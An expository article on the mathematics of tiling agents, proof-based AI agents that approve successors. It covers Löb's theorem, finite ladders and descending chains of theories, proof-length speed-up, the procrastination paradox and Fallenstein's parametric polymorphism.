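# Proof-length costs when each successor agent reasons in a weaker theory

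## Agents that act only on proofs, and why their successors get weaker theories

A tiling agent is a program, in a mathematical model of self-improving AI, whose rule for acting allows it to build further agents that follow the same rule. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced the idea in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. The name refers to the repeating pattern of floor tiles. A parent agent approves a successor very like itself, with the same goal, and that successor approves another.

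The agents in this model act only on proofs, because errors compound. If each generation has a one per cent chance of making a mistake when it approves the next, a line of a hundred generations has only about a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistake. Proofs avoid this problem because anything proved from true axioms is true. Each agent therefore has a theory, meaning a set of axioms with rules of proof, and every theory here contains at least Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can express statements about what a program will do, because a program is a string of symbols and strings can be coded as numbers.

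Some work on tiling no longer uses proof-based agents. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts that these agents ran into a difficulty with Löb's theorem, and that Stuart Armstrong then pointed out that agents who reason with probabilities avoid that particular difficulty. The paper sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. Proof-based agents remain the case in which one can count exactly how many symbols of proof safe succession requires.

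### The rule for acting

Suppose an agent has the goal G, say "someone or something seals the leak in this tank". Write ∅ for the default outcome, in which nothing of importance happens and the tank stays as it was. An agent with theory T does an action b only after it has found a proof in T of this statement:

> If the agent does b, then G or ∅ follows.

If the agent finds no such proof for any action, it does nothing, which the designer has arranged to lead to the default outcome ∅. The rule has to mention ∅ because a parent cannot know beforehand whether its successor will find a proof.

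Building a successor is an action, so the same rule applies. The parent, with theory T₁, must prove that building a successor with theory T₀ leads to G or ∅. It can reason as follows.

1. The successor's source code lets it do b only after a proof search in T₀ succeeds. So whatever b the successor does, T₀ proves "doing b leads to G or ∅".
2. If the successor does nothing, ∅ follows.
3. **T₀ proves "doing b leads to G or ∅"; therefore doing b does lead to G or ∅.**
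4. Whether the successor acts or not, G or ∅ follows, and the parent has the proof it needs.

Everything except step 3 is routine reasoning about source code. Step 3 is an inference from the existence of a proof to the truth of its conclusion, and an agent that acts only on proofs needs an axiom or a theorem that permits this inference. The statements that permit it form the soundness schema of T₀, which has one axiom for each formula φ: "for every x, if T₀ proves φ(x), then φ(x)". In step 3, φ(b) is "doing b leads to G or ∅".

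A parent could avoid the step by working out in advance what its successor will do, and with which proof, and then checking that proof itself. But the parent would then have done all of the successor's thinking and would gain nothing by building it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to reason about the successor's actions only in general terms, as "every action b that it might take". They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

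The difficulty also appears without any self-improvement. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own theory. The assistant reports that it has proved the sentence the machine was waiting for. Although the machine knows exactly how the assistant works, it cannot act on the report. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed. In another case, the machine has a short proof that some proof exists, but the proof itself is astronomically long, so the machine cannot check it.

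None of this arises when an outside checker examines every proof. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a working program that accepts changes to its own interpreter only when the proof checker Lean has verified a proof about the change.

### Löb's theorem and the step it blocks

If a parent and its successor use the same theory T, the parent needs T to prove T's own soundness schema. Löb's theorem rules this out if T is consistent.

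Stating it requires the distinction that Levine (2026) draws in *Math for AI safety* between "T ⊢ φ" and "□φ". "T ⊢ φ" is a statement made outside the theory T that a proof of φ in T exists. "□φ" is a sentence of arithmetic that expresses the same fact through number codes, and T's own proofs can use it.

> **Löb's theorem.** For any sentence φ, if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only for sentences φ that T already proves, even though it seems that any sensible theory should prove the implication for every φ.

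The proof uses three facts about provability: if T proves σ, then T proves □σ; T proves that □(σ → π) and □σ together imply □π; and T proves □σ → □□σ. The proof also uses Gödel's method of self-reference, which gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). Now assume T proves □φ → φ.

1. T proves L → (□L → φ), by the choice of L.
2. T proves □L → □(□L → φ), by putting a box around line 1 and distributing it.
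3. T proves □L → (□□L → □φ), by distributing the box once more.
4. T proves □L → □φ, because □L already gives □□L.
5. T proves □L → φ, by the assumption.
6. Line 5 is the right-hand side of the equivalence that defines L, so T proves L, and hence T proves □L.
7. Lines 5 and 6 give φ.

In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) carried out the whole argument in Lean, including the three facts about provability, for every theory that contains a modest fragment of PA and has a suitably simple list of axioms. When φ is "0 = 1", Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is that a theory that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

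In step 3, when both agents use T, the parent needs T to prove "for every b, if T proves φ(b), then φ(b)". A proof of "for every b, φ(b)" yields a proof of each φ(b), so Löb's theorem applies to the general statement, and T must already prove that every action open to the successor leads to G or ∅. The successor could then choose among its actions at random, without searching for proofs. Proof search is useful only if T cannot prove that some available action is good, but in that case the parent cannot complete step 3. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

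Weaver shows that loosening the rule, so that a proof of □A allows whatever a proof of A allows, settles the case of the assistant but not a harder one. A parent reasoning in general terms has "for every n, T proves A(n)" and needs to conclude "for every n, A(n)". No consistent theory T that contains PA and has a computable list of axioms can always make that inference. Let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". If n is not such a code, a mechanical check confirms it, and T can reproduce that check, so T proves A(n). If n is such a code, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves "for every n, T proves A(n)". If T could then infer "for every n, A(n)", it would prove its own consistency.

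### The finite ladder

A parent can still give its successor a weaker theory than its own. Let T+0 be a theory T whose theorems are all true, let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema of T, let T+2 be T+1 together with the soundness schema of T+1, and so on. The added sentences are true, because if everything T proves is true, then so is each sentence "if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)", and the same reasoning applies at each later step. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here, since no theory in the sequence proves its own soundness schema.

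A parent that uses T+3 can now complete step 3 for a successor that uses T+2. That successor can do the same for an agent at T+1, and that agent for one at T+0. There the line stops. The agent at T+0 can still act on its own proofs, but it finds no theory below it on the ladder whose schema it can prove. An agent that starts at T+k has at most k generations of successors, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this limited supply its telomere, after the caps on chromosomes that shorten when a cell divides. (The count covers successors whose theory still contains T. PA proves the soundness of certain fragments of itself, so an agent at the bottom could build something weaker still, but it would be giving up axioms that the whole line started with.)

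A larger k allows more generations, but the chain still ends, even if it starts from an infinite level. The theory T+ω combines all the finite levels, but an agent that uses it must choose a particular T+n for its successor, which leaves n more generations. Chains from higher infinite levels of this kind also end, because the ordinals, which index these levels, have no infinite descending sequence. Infinite descending chains of theories do exist, but they need a different construction.

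When each successor gets a weaker theory, the well-known problem is that the sequence eventually ends. A second problem begins with the first successor, whose theory proves less than its parent's and sometimes needs much longer proofs for the same theorems.

### Measuring proofs

A proof is a list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the rules. Its length here is the total number of symbols it contains, the measure Freund and Pakhomov (2017) use in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*. Counting lines would be a poor substitute, since a single line can be enormous. The choice of proof system matters little as long as the system lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it. Pudlák (2016) explains in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that the standard systems of this kind translate into one another with at most a polynomial increase in length.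 Systems that don't allow lemmas can need proofs that are longer by more than any fixed stack of exponentials.

Numbers inside a proof are written in binary, so a million takes twenty digits rather than the million 1s needed to write it as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. The length of a sentence about a large number N therefore grows only with the logarithm of N, and a proof whose length is proportional to N is exponentially longer than the sentence it proves.

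Two classes of sentence matter for everything that follows.

- A Δ0 statement is one that a single bounded check settles. Example: "no odd number below 1,000 equals the sum of its smaller divisors".
- A Π1 statement has the form "for all x, a bounded check of x succeeds". Example: "no odd number at all equals the sum of its smaller divisors".

The consistency of a theory T can be stated with or without a bound on proof length. Con(T) is the Π1 sentence "no proof in T ends in a contradiction". Con_T(N) is the sentence "no proof in T of at most N symbols ends in a contradiction", so Con_PA(1000), for instance, concerns only proofs that would fit on a page. In *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), Con(T) is explicitly the sentence "for all x, Con_T(x)".

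By Gödel's theorem, a consistent T never proves Con(T). But T does prove Con_T(N) for each particular N, since one can list every string of at most N symbols and verify that none of them is a proof of a contradiction. Freund and Pakhomov note that this list grows exponentially with N. With an alphabet of twenty symbols and N equal to 100, it has about 10¹³⁰ entries. The remaining question is how short the shortest proof of Con_T(N) can be. Pudlák credits Harvey Friedman with posing this question in 1979, as a version of Gödel's theorem for proofs of limited length.

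### Lost theorems and longer proofs

When an agent that reasons in T+1 builds a successor that reasons in T, the successor can no longer prove some theorems. For example, T+1 proves Con(T) immediately from its soundness schema, since the schema implies that 0 = 1 would be true if T proved it, but T has no proof of Con(T) of any length.

The theorems a successor loses need not be about logic. Freund and Pakhomov work with a hierarchy of functions in which each level repeatedly applies the function before it: level 0 adds one to n, level 1 takes n to 2n + 1, level 2 takes 3 to 63, and level 3 takes 3 to a number with far more than 2⁷⁰ binary digits. The hierarchy continues through infinite levels up to the ordinal ε₀, where the function is computable but grows too fast for PA to prove that it always returns a value. The statement that it always does is equivalent to part of the soundness schema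 of PA, so an agent at PA+1 proves it and its successor at PA cannot. But the successor loses only the general statement. For each particular n, PA still proves that the function has a value at n, and Freund and Pakhomov show that these proofs grow only polynomially in length with n.

The weaker theory still proves other theorems, but with longer proofs. Logicians call this effect speed-up, since the stronger theory has much shorter proofs of the same theorems. Saitou and Noguchi verified an example in Lean that fits this sequence of theories well. Let supexp be a function that stacks exponentials, with supexp(2) = 16 and supexp(3) = 2²⁵⁶. For a chosen number e, Gödel's self-reference yields a sentence S equivalent to "no proof of S in T has a code below supexp(e)". In their coding, a proof of n characters has a code of roughly 2ⁿ.

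If T is sound, S is true, because otherwise T would prove a false sentence. S is also provable in T, since only finitely many codes lie below supexp(e) and a proof can check each one. But every proof of S in T has a code of at least supexp(e). At e = 4, that already means about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ characters, more than any physical machine could write down.

In T+1, S has a proof of a few lines. If S were false, there would be a proof of S in T, and S would then be true by the soundness schema of T. This is a contradiction, so S holds. The formal proof must also derive the equivalence that defines S, which lengthens it by an amount that hardly depends on e.

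S is an artificial sentence, but the effect is general. Saitou and Noguchi also verified a theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski that covers any T of the kind described above and any sentence σ that T does not prove. For any computable function f, however fast-growing, T has a theorem π whose shortest proof in T has a code larger than f applied to the code of its shortest proof in T + σ. Since σ can be Con(T), this holds at every step down the ladder. The theorem guarantees only that such a π exists, not that such theorems are common or that an agent doing ordinary work would ever meet one. How much longer the proofs of more natural sentences become is a separate and harder question.

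The two losses look the same to an agent with a finite budget for proof searches, because the search finds no proof in either case. If T does not prove Con(T), the only remedy is a new axiom that makes the theory stronger, and the parent may be unable to approve a stronger theory. If T proves S but only with an extremely long proof, the parent can give the successor S as an extra axiom. This shortens the proof of S to one line and leaves the theory's theorems unchanged.

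## Choosing a chain of theories that never runs out

The finite ladder ends at its lowest level. A line of agents with no last generation needs an endless sequence of theories, each weaker than the one before, and a designer has to define that sequence without a lowest theory to start from.

From here on, subscripts indicate the generation. T₀ is the first agent's theory, T₁ is its successor's, and so on. A higher number therefore means a weaker theory, the reverse of the numbering in the ladder.

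### The naive chain

The obvious definition takes one step of the ladder and repeats it without end:

> Tₙ consists of PA and the soundness schema of Tₙ₊₁.

If such theories worked, every parent in an endless line could trust its successor's proofs.

The definition looks circular. The axioms of T₀ mention provability in T₁, whose axioms mention provability in T₂, and no theory further down stands on its own. Gödel's method of self-reference solves this problem, because it yields one formula that defines provability at all levels at once. The definition also leaves no freedom. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, writes up a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein, from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, that any two sequences that fit it have the same theorems at every level. For once, Löb's theorem helps:

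1. Let U and V be two sequences that fit the definition, and let E be the sentence "for every n, Uₙ and Vₙ have the same theorems". Suppose PA proves E.
2. Every Uₙ contains PA, so every Uₙ proves E.
3. The axioms of Uₙ mention provability in Uₙ₊₁, and those of Vₙ mention provability in Vₙ₊₁. Given E, these amount to the same thing, so Uₙ proves every axiom of Vₙ. In the same way, Vₙ proves every axiom of Uₙ.
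4. So E is true. PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so PA proves "if PA proves E, then E". By Löb's theorem, PA proves E.

The inconsistency of the naive chain now follows by renumbering.

1. Shift the chain by one place, so that the new level n is the old Tₙ₊₁. The definition reads the same at every level, so the shifted chain fits it too.
2. By the uniqueness result, PA proves that T₀ and T₁ have the same theorems. In effect, adding 1 to every level number in a proof at level 0 turns it into a proof at level 1. In particular, PA proves that if T₀ proves 0 = 1, then so does T₁.
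3. T₀ proves that T₁ does not prove 0 = 1. This is the soundness schema with "0 = 1" for φ.
4. T₀ contains PA, so lines 2 and 3 together give a proof in T₀ that T₀ is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, T₀ is inconsistent. The same argument works at every level.

Stiennon also gives a shorter argument. An inconsistent theory proves every φ, so its soundness schema amounts to asserting every sentence. A sequence with the same inconsistent theory at every level therefore fits the definition, and by uniqueness it is the only sequence that does. An agent on this chain could find a proof in favour of any action.

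### Herreshoff's soundness chain

Herreshoff's repair, published in the tiling paper with Yudkowsky, attaches a condition to each level. It refers to ZF, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which is far stronger than PA and serves as a foundation for most of mathematics. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF". The soundness chain is then:

> Tₙ consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom "if ψ(n), then for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x)".

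If ZF is in fact consistent, PA proves ψ(n) for any particular n by a mechanical check. A parent at level n can therefore discharge the condition and use its successor's full soundness schema.

The general statement "for all n, ψ(n)" says that ZF is consistent. PA cannot prove it, because ZF proves everything that PA does about numbers, so a proof in PA would also be a proof in ZF of ZF's own consistency. The renumbering argument fails because PA proves each instance ψ(n) but not the general statement. Shifting the chain by one place replaces the condition ψ(n) with ψ(n+1), which must be checked separately. The shifted chain therefore fits a different definition, and the uniqueness result no longer identifies T₀ with T₁.

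The idea is older than tiling agents. Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, studied such a chain as an example of ungrounded provability statements. Ascending theories come from repeated reflection on what one already accepts, whereas descending ones, in Visser's phrase, "rest on presumption". Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, reprove Visser's theorem with almost the same condition as Herreshoff's, namely that no number up to n encodes a contradiction in ZF.

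Jacob Hilton gave the argument that the repaired chain is consistent, and the online note *Waterfall Truth Predicates* adapts it to a chain of truth definitions. For the soundness chain, the argument is as follows.

1. Work inside ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction.
2. PA can verify that ψ(n) is false, so the extra axioms of Tₙ have a false condition and add nothing. Tₙ has the same theorems as PA.
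3. The smaller numbers all meet the condition. So Tₙ₋₁ is PA with the soundness schema of PA, which is the ladder theory PA+1. Then Tₙ₋₂ is PA+2, and so on up to T₀, which is PA+n.
4. ZF proves that every level of this finite ladder is consistent. Hence ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or, turned round, "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".
5. Now step outside ZF and suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZF can verify the contradiction, so by line 4 it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too.

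If T₀ is consistent, so are all the lower levels. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove this by exhibiting the contradiction. Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, using its soundness schema, so Tₙ would be inconsistent too, and so on up to T₀.

The repair has a serious defect, because every theory on the chain proves that ZF is inconsistent. If we add Con(ZF) to every level, it implies every condition ψ(n), so the conditions can be removed. The soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ covers sentences of the form "if Con(ZF), then φ", so it also covers whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves with the help of Con(ZF). The result is the naive chain with PA + Con(ZF) in place of PA, which is inconsistent for the same reason as before. Since Tₙ + Con(ZF) is inconsistent, Tₙ proves that Con(ZF) is false.

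T₀ therefore proves of each number separately that it does not encode a contradiction in ZF, and also proves that some number does. It is still consistent, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of these facts. But if ZF is consistent, an agent on this chain acts on a theory with a false theorem.

### The procrastination problem

A false theorem about set theory can harm even an agent with a practical task, such as looking after a water tank. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe an example in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. An agent's goal is for somebody to press a certain button, at any time. At each time step, the agent can press the button or wait. It reasons: "If I wait, then at the next step I will either press the button or have a proof that it still gets pressed later. Either way it gets pressed, so I may wait."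 Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. This is called the procrastination paradox.

In the formal version, pressing has utility 1, and waiting has the utility of whatever the agent does next. A single theory that proved its own soundness schema would prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing.

The soundness chain permits the same reasoning one level at a time. Suppose the agent at level n waits if it finds a proof in Tₙ that some agent presses the button after step n. Tₙ proves that the agent at level n+1 either presses the button or has found a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that some agent presses it later. By the soundness schema, Tₙ also proves that if such a proof exists, some agent does press the button later. So Tₙ proves that the button is pressed after step n, and the agent at level n waits. This holds for every n, so the button is never pressed, even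 though every theory on the chain proves that it will be.

An ordinary theory such as ZF with the axiom of choice (ZFC) does better here because it proves less. If parent and successor both use ZFC, the parent cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They report that the paradox also arises, in almost the same form, in a system by Christiano and others that replaces proofs with probabilities to get round Löb's theorem.

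"Somebody presses the button at some time" is a Σ1 statement, meaning it has the form "for some x, a bounded check of x succeeds". If it is false, no finite amount of watching can refute it, so each agent can leave the work to the next without anyone catching a mistake. "Someone or something seals the leak in this tank" is also a Σ1 statement, as long as it has no deadline.

### The consistency chain

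Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found a chain whose theories are all true by asking for less trust at each step. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines it as follows, with ψ(n) now referring to ZFC, which makes no difference to the argument:

> Tₙ := PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁))

Hilton's argument, with small changes, shows that every Tₙ is consistent if ZFC is. If ZFC were inconsistent, some Tₙ would have the same theorems as PA, the theory before it would be PA + Con(PA), and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent.

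The only axiom Tₙ adds to PA is "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent", which is true because Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Everything that follows from PA and a true axiom is true, so every theory on this chain is sound. This argument does not work for the soundness chain, because the consistency of Tₙ₊₁ does not guarantee that all of its theorems are true.

A parent still needs to infer from "my successor has a proof" that the conclusion holds. Con(Tₙ₊₁) supports this inference for Π1 statements:

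1. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves a Π1 statement φ, and φ is false.
2. Then some number is a counterexample, and a bounded check confirms it.
3. PA can reproduce this check, so PA proves that φ is false. Tₙ₊₁ contains PA, so it proves this too.
4. Tₙ₊₁ then proves both φ and its negation, contrary to Con(Tₙ₊₁). So φ is true.

Tₙ can carry out this argument. The agent's rule concerns statements such as "if the agent does b, then G", which is Π1 whenever G is Π1 and a bounded check can determine whether the agent does b. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", provided that a bounded computation can determine whether the world still exists at time t. The leak goal is also suitable once it has a deadline, because "someone seals the leak within a year" is a Δ0 statement if the tank and its surroundings are computable, and every Δ0 statement is Π1.

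Deadlines also remove the procrastination problem. If the button has to be pressed by step 100, the agent at step 100 cannot justify leaving it to a later step, because a sound theory cannot prove that a later step would meet the deadline.

Many goals have neither a deadline nor the form of a prohibition, but some of these fit as well. In the model of Fallenstein and Soares, a component that the agent does not trust proposes an action together with a proof that it is worth at least as much as a fixed fallback. The agent checks the proof, and if the check fails it takes the fallback. Worth here means utility added up over all future steps, with a weight γₜ on step t that shrinks so fast that the total weight is finite. The comparison involves two infinite sums, yet it is equivalent to this statement:

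> For all T and T′, the weighted utility of the action up to step T, plus all the weight remaining after T, is at least the weighted utility of the fallback up to step T′.

The left side credits the action with the best possible future after step T. If the action is worse than the fallback, the remaining weight eventually becomes too small to make up the difference, and some pair T, T′ violates the inequality. Each instance is a finite calculation when the utilities, the weights and their total are computable fractions, so the whole statement is Π1. For example, if the weights halve at every step and add up to 1, utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and an action is worse by a thousandth, then the instance with T = T′ = 11 fails. Discounting of this kind also resolves the button example, because a later press is worth less than one now, so waiting is provably worse.

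The theories in this chain get weaker. Tₙ proves every theorem of Tₙ₊₁, because the extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁ is a Π1 statement and Tₙ can prove the Π1 theorems of its successor. But Tₙ also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So each generation loses at least one theorem, and some of the theorems it keeps need longer proofs.

The theories in the chain keep getting weaker, but their proof-theoretic ordinals eventually stop falling. A theory's proof-theoretic ordinal is the upper limit on the lengths of the orderings that the theory can prove to have no infinite descent. It can only fall or stay the same at each step down the chain, and ordinals cannot fall infinitely often, so it is constant from some level on. Past that level, later generations lose only the ability to prove statements that don't affect the ordinal, such as the consistency of the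 theory one step down. Fallenstein conjectured that the ordinal is the same at every level and equal to that of PA, but had not checked.

### Which endless chains can exist

Both repaired chains depend on the gap between proving each ψ(n) separately and proving that ψ(n) holds for every n. A theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay, which answered a question of Haim Gaifman's, shows that no other definition avoids such a gap. As Łełyk and Walsh state it, there is a computable sequence of sound theories containing PA in which each proves the next consistent. But there is no computable sequence of consistent theories for which PA proves, in one general proof, that each proves the next consistent.

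Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, give a proof of the negative half that again shifts the chain one place. A chain is certified if its first theory is consistent and PA proves the general statement about its links. Let D be the sentence "there is a certified chain".

1. Suppose D is true, take a certified chain, and remove its first theory T₀.
2. T₀ proves that the rest is a certified chain. It proves that T₁ is consistent, and because it contains PA it also proves the facts about the later links.
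3. So T₀ proves D. Since T₀ is consistent and contains PA, PA + D is consistent.
4. PA + D can carry out lines 1 to 3, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, and D is false.

A parent on the consistency chain can thus approve its successor, though PA cannot guarantee that every later generation will be able to do the same. The rule for acting does not require this guarantee, because a successor that finds no proof does nothing, which leads to the default outcome.

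To describe how much trust an endless chain could support, we can grade statements as logicians do, by how often "for all" and "for some" alternate. A Π2 statement has the form "for all x there is some y such that a bounded check succeeds", for example "whenever a leak appears, someone eventually seals it". A Σ2 statement has the form "for some x, for all y, a bounded check succeeds", and a Π3 statement puts "for all" in front of a Σ2 statement. A theory is 1-consistent if it is compatible with every true Π1 statement, and then every Σ1 or Π2 statement it proves is true. It is 2-consistent if it is compatible with every true Π2 statement, and then every Σ2 or Π3 statement it proves is true.

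Pakhomov and Walsh prove that there is no computable sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next, whether or not PA can certify the links. Their argument is the one above without the certificate. "Every link holds" is a Π2 statement because it asserts that a proof exists for every n. A 2-consistent T₀ is compatible with every true Π2 statement, so line 2 of the argument holds without PA.

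It follows that no theory in a computable chain with full soundness schemas can be 2-consistent, because the soundness schema of a theory implies that the theory is 2-consistent. Each theory in the chain therefore has false theorems, and the ordinary whole numbers do not satisfy its axioms. Its only models are nonstandard, meaning that they satisfy the axioms of PA but contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. In a model of the soundness chain, one of these extra elements serves as "the code of a contradiction in ZF". The chain is finite inside the model, and it appears endless from outside only because its length is larger than every ordinary number.

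Pakhomov and Walsh use this effect one grade lower, where an endless chain of 1-consistent theories does exist. They start from elementary arithmetic (EA), a weak fragment of PA, and add a sentence φₙ. This sentence asserts that some proof p in a stronger fragment of PA establishes a false Σ1 statement, and that a ladder of p − n steps over EA is sound for Π2 statements. Both fragments are sound, so φₙ is false. Pakhomov and Walsh use a version of Gödel's theorem to show that EA + φₙ still has no false Π2 consequences. For each number up to n, EA can prove that it isn't p. EA + φₙ therefore proves that p is larger than n, so at least one step of the ladder remains, and that EA + φₙ₊₁ is sound for Π2 statements.

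On this chain, a parent can approve a successor with the goal "somebody presses the button at some time". The procrastination problem does not return, because if a 1-consistent theory proves that somebody will press the button later, then somebody will. So the line of agents can't defer forever. However, the agents have to give up PA, because PA proves that the stronger fragment is sound and therefore refutes φₙ. Building such a chain over PA would require replacing that fragment with a theory whose soundness PA cannot prove.

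Perhaps a chain that no program can generate would do better. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) listed as open whether such a chain exists for 2-consistency if a program may approximate the sequence and correct each entry finitely often. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on whether the formula specifying the sequence picks out the axioms of each theory or a program that lists them. If it picks out a program, the parent may prove either that whatever program fits the formula is trustworthy or that the particular program is. Their results, for chains in which each theory proves the m-consistency of the next, use formulas with m alternating blocks of "for all" and "for some", called Σₘ if they begin with "for some" and Πₘ if they begin with "for all".

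| What the formula picks out | Chains exist | No chains exist |
|---|---|---|
| The axioms of each theory | With Σₘ formulas for every m; with Πₘ₋₁ formulas for m ≥ 2, over a stronger base theory | With Σₘ₋₁ formulas, for m ≥ 2 |
| A program; the parent trusts whatever fits the formula | With Πₘ formulas for every m | With Σₘ formulas, for m ≥ 2 |
| A program; the parent trusts that particular program | Computable chains for m = 0 and m = 1 | With Σₘ formulas, for m ≥ 2, if each theory proves that the formula picks out something at the next level |

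The positive results for m ≥ 2 are of little use to a designer. If each agent computes its successor's theory from its own by a fixed method, the resulting chain is computable, and every row for m ≥ 2 excludes computable chains. For theories about sets of numbers as well as numbers, Pakhomov and Walsh show that there is no infinite descending sequence, computable or not, at the level of soundness called Π¹₁.

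### Matching the chain to the goal

The consistency chain is the natural default for agents that keep PA and need a chain with no last generation. The first thing to check is whether the goal can be restated with a deadline, as a prohibition, or as discounted utility. If none of these works and the number of generations has a known limit, the finite ladder is better than the soundness chain, because all the ladder's theories are true.

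| Chain | Goals it supports | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Finite ladder | Any goal | The line ends after a fixed number of successors |
| Naive chain | None | Every theory is inconsistent, so an agent can justify any action |
| Soundness chain | Reliable for Π1 goals only, although parents can approve successors for any goal | Every theory proves that ZF is inconsistent; agents put off goals without a deadline forever |
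| Consistency chain | Π1 goals: prohibitions, goals with a deadline, discounted utility in a computable environment | Parents cannot approve successors in general for goals of the form "at some time" |
| 1-consistency chain over EA | Goals up to Π2, including "at some time" and "whenever x happens, y eventually follows" | The added axioms are false, and PA refutes them |
| Computable chain of 2-consistent theories, each proving the next 2-consistent | None | No such chain exists |

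## Designs that keep the same theory in every generation

Fallenstein and Soares conclude from Löb's theorem that a line of agents that needs the full soundness schema cannot keep one theory throughout. Fallenstein had already found a partial way round this, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included in their 2013 tiling paper. All the agents share one set of axioms, and the parent accepts the successor's theorems with a number in them slightly reduced. The design is called parametric polymorphism, after the programming term for code that works the same way whatever type of data it receives.

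### A theory with an unknown number in it

Take PA and add a symbol κ (kappa) that stands for some whole number, without fixing which one. Then add an axiom for each formula φ, which may mention κ:

> If κ > 0, then for every n, if Tκ proves φ(n), then φ(n) holds with κ replaced by κ−1.

The axioms of Tκ refer to provability in Tκ itself, which Gödel's method of self-reference permits. If Tκ proves "the tank stays sealed for κ hours" and κ > 0, the corresponding axiom gives only "the tank stays sealed for κ−1 hours". When a statement φ does not mention κ, replacing κ with κ−1 changes nothing, so the axiom is the ordinary soundness schema with the added condition κ > 0.

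Tκ is true for every value of κ, by induction:

1. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails. The added axioms then assert nothing, and the rest is PA.
2. Suppose the axioms are true when κ is k. Then everything Tκ proves is true when κ is k.
3. Now let κ be k+1. The added axioms assert that the theorems of Tκ hold with κ−1, which is k, in place of κ. Line 2 established exactly this, so the axioms are true when κ is k+1.

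Substituting "0 = 1" for φ in the schema gives "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". By Gödel's theorem, Tκ therefore cannot prove κ > 0, and the reason is that line 1 allows κ to be 0. Since line 1 allows every other number too, no agent can prove that κ exceeds a given number or that it has an upper limit. The design is useful because anything Tκ proves about κ is true for every value of κ. If Tκ proves "the tank stays sealed for κ hours", then the tank stays sealed for ever.

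Tκ is in effect the finite ladder with the level number left open. With κ = 0, it proves the same arithmetic as PA. With κ = 1, the schema amounts to the soundness schema of PA, which gives PA+1, and κ = 2 gives PA+2.

### One step of time for one unit of κ

Suppose that an agent acts at every time step, and write Safe(t, m) for "nothing goes wrong in the m steps that begin with step t". The agent at step t does b only after it has found a proof in Tκ of this statement:

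> If the agent does b at step t, then Safe(t, κ).

A parent at step t wants to build a successor with the same theory and the same rule. It reasons in Tκ:

1. If κ is 0, there are no steps to cover and Safe(t, κ) holds trivially. So suppose κ > 0.
2. Building the successor does no harm during step t. The parent can check this directly.
3. Whatever b the successor does at step t+1, Tκ proves "if the successor does b, then Safe(t+1, κ)".
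4. By the schema, Safe(t+1, κ−1) follows.
5. Step t and the κ−1 steps after it make κ steps, so Safe(t, κ) holds.

If the successor finds no proof, it does nothing, which is safe by design. Suppose κ is 10. The successor's proof covers steps t+1 to t+10. The schema lets the parent rely on only the first nine, but the parent also has step t, which makes ten. The argument doesn't depend on t, so every successor can repeat it.

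The argument works only for goals that a designer can express as a condition on each time step. The goal "somebody presses the button at some time" cannot be expressed this way, so the design avoids the procrastination problem. Adding a deadline makes the goal expressible, as a condition on the last permitted step.

Fallenstein also sketched a stronger version in which κ can be an infinite ordinal. This allows goals such as "press the button eventually, and choose the deadline later". An agent at ω, the first infinite ordinal, can put off the choice for a while, but every ordinal below ω is finite, so lowering κ eventually fixes a deadline.

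### Where the loss hides

The axioms never change, so any proof the parent can find is also available to its successor at the same length.

However, the shared theory Tκ is a conservative extension of PA, meaning that every theorem of Tκ that does not mention κ is already a theorem of PA. Replacing κ with 0 throughout a Tκ proof of such a theorem turns each added axiom into "if 0 > 0, then …", which PA proves immediately. The result is a PA proof of about the same length, so Tκ shortens proofs of these theorems by at most a constant factor. An agent that uses Tκ cannot prove Con(PA), which the first agent on the consistency chain can prove.

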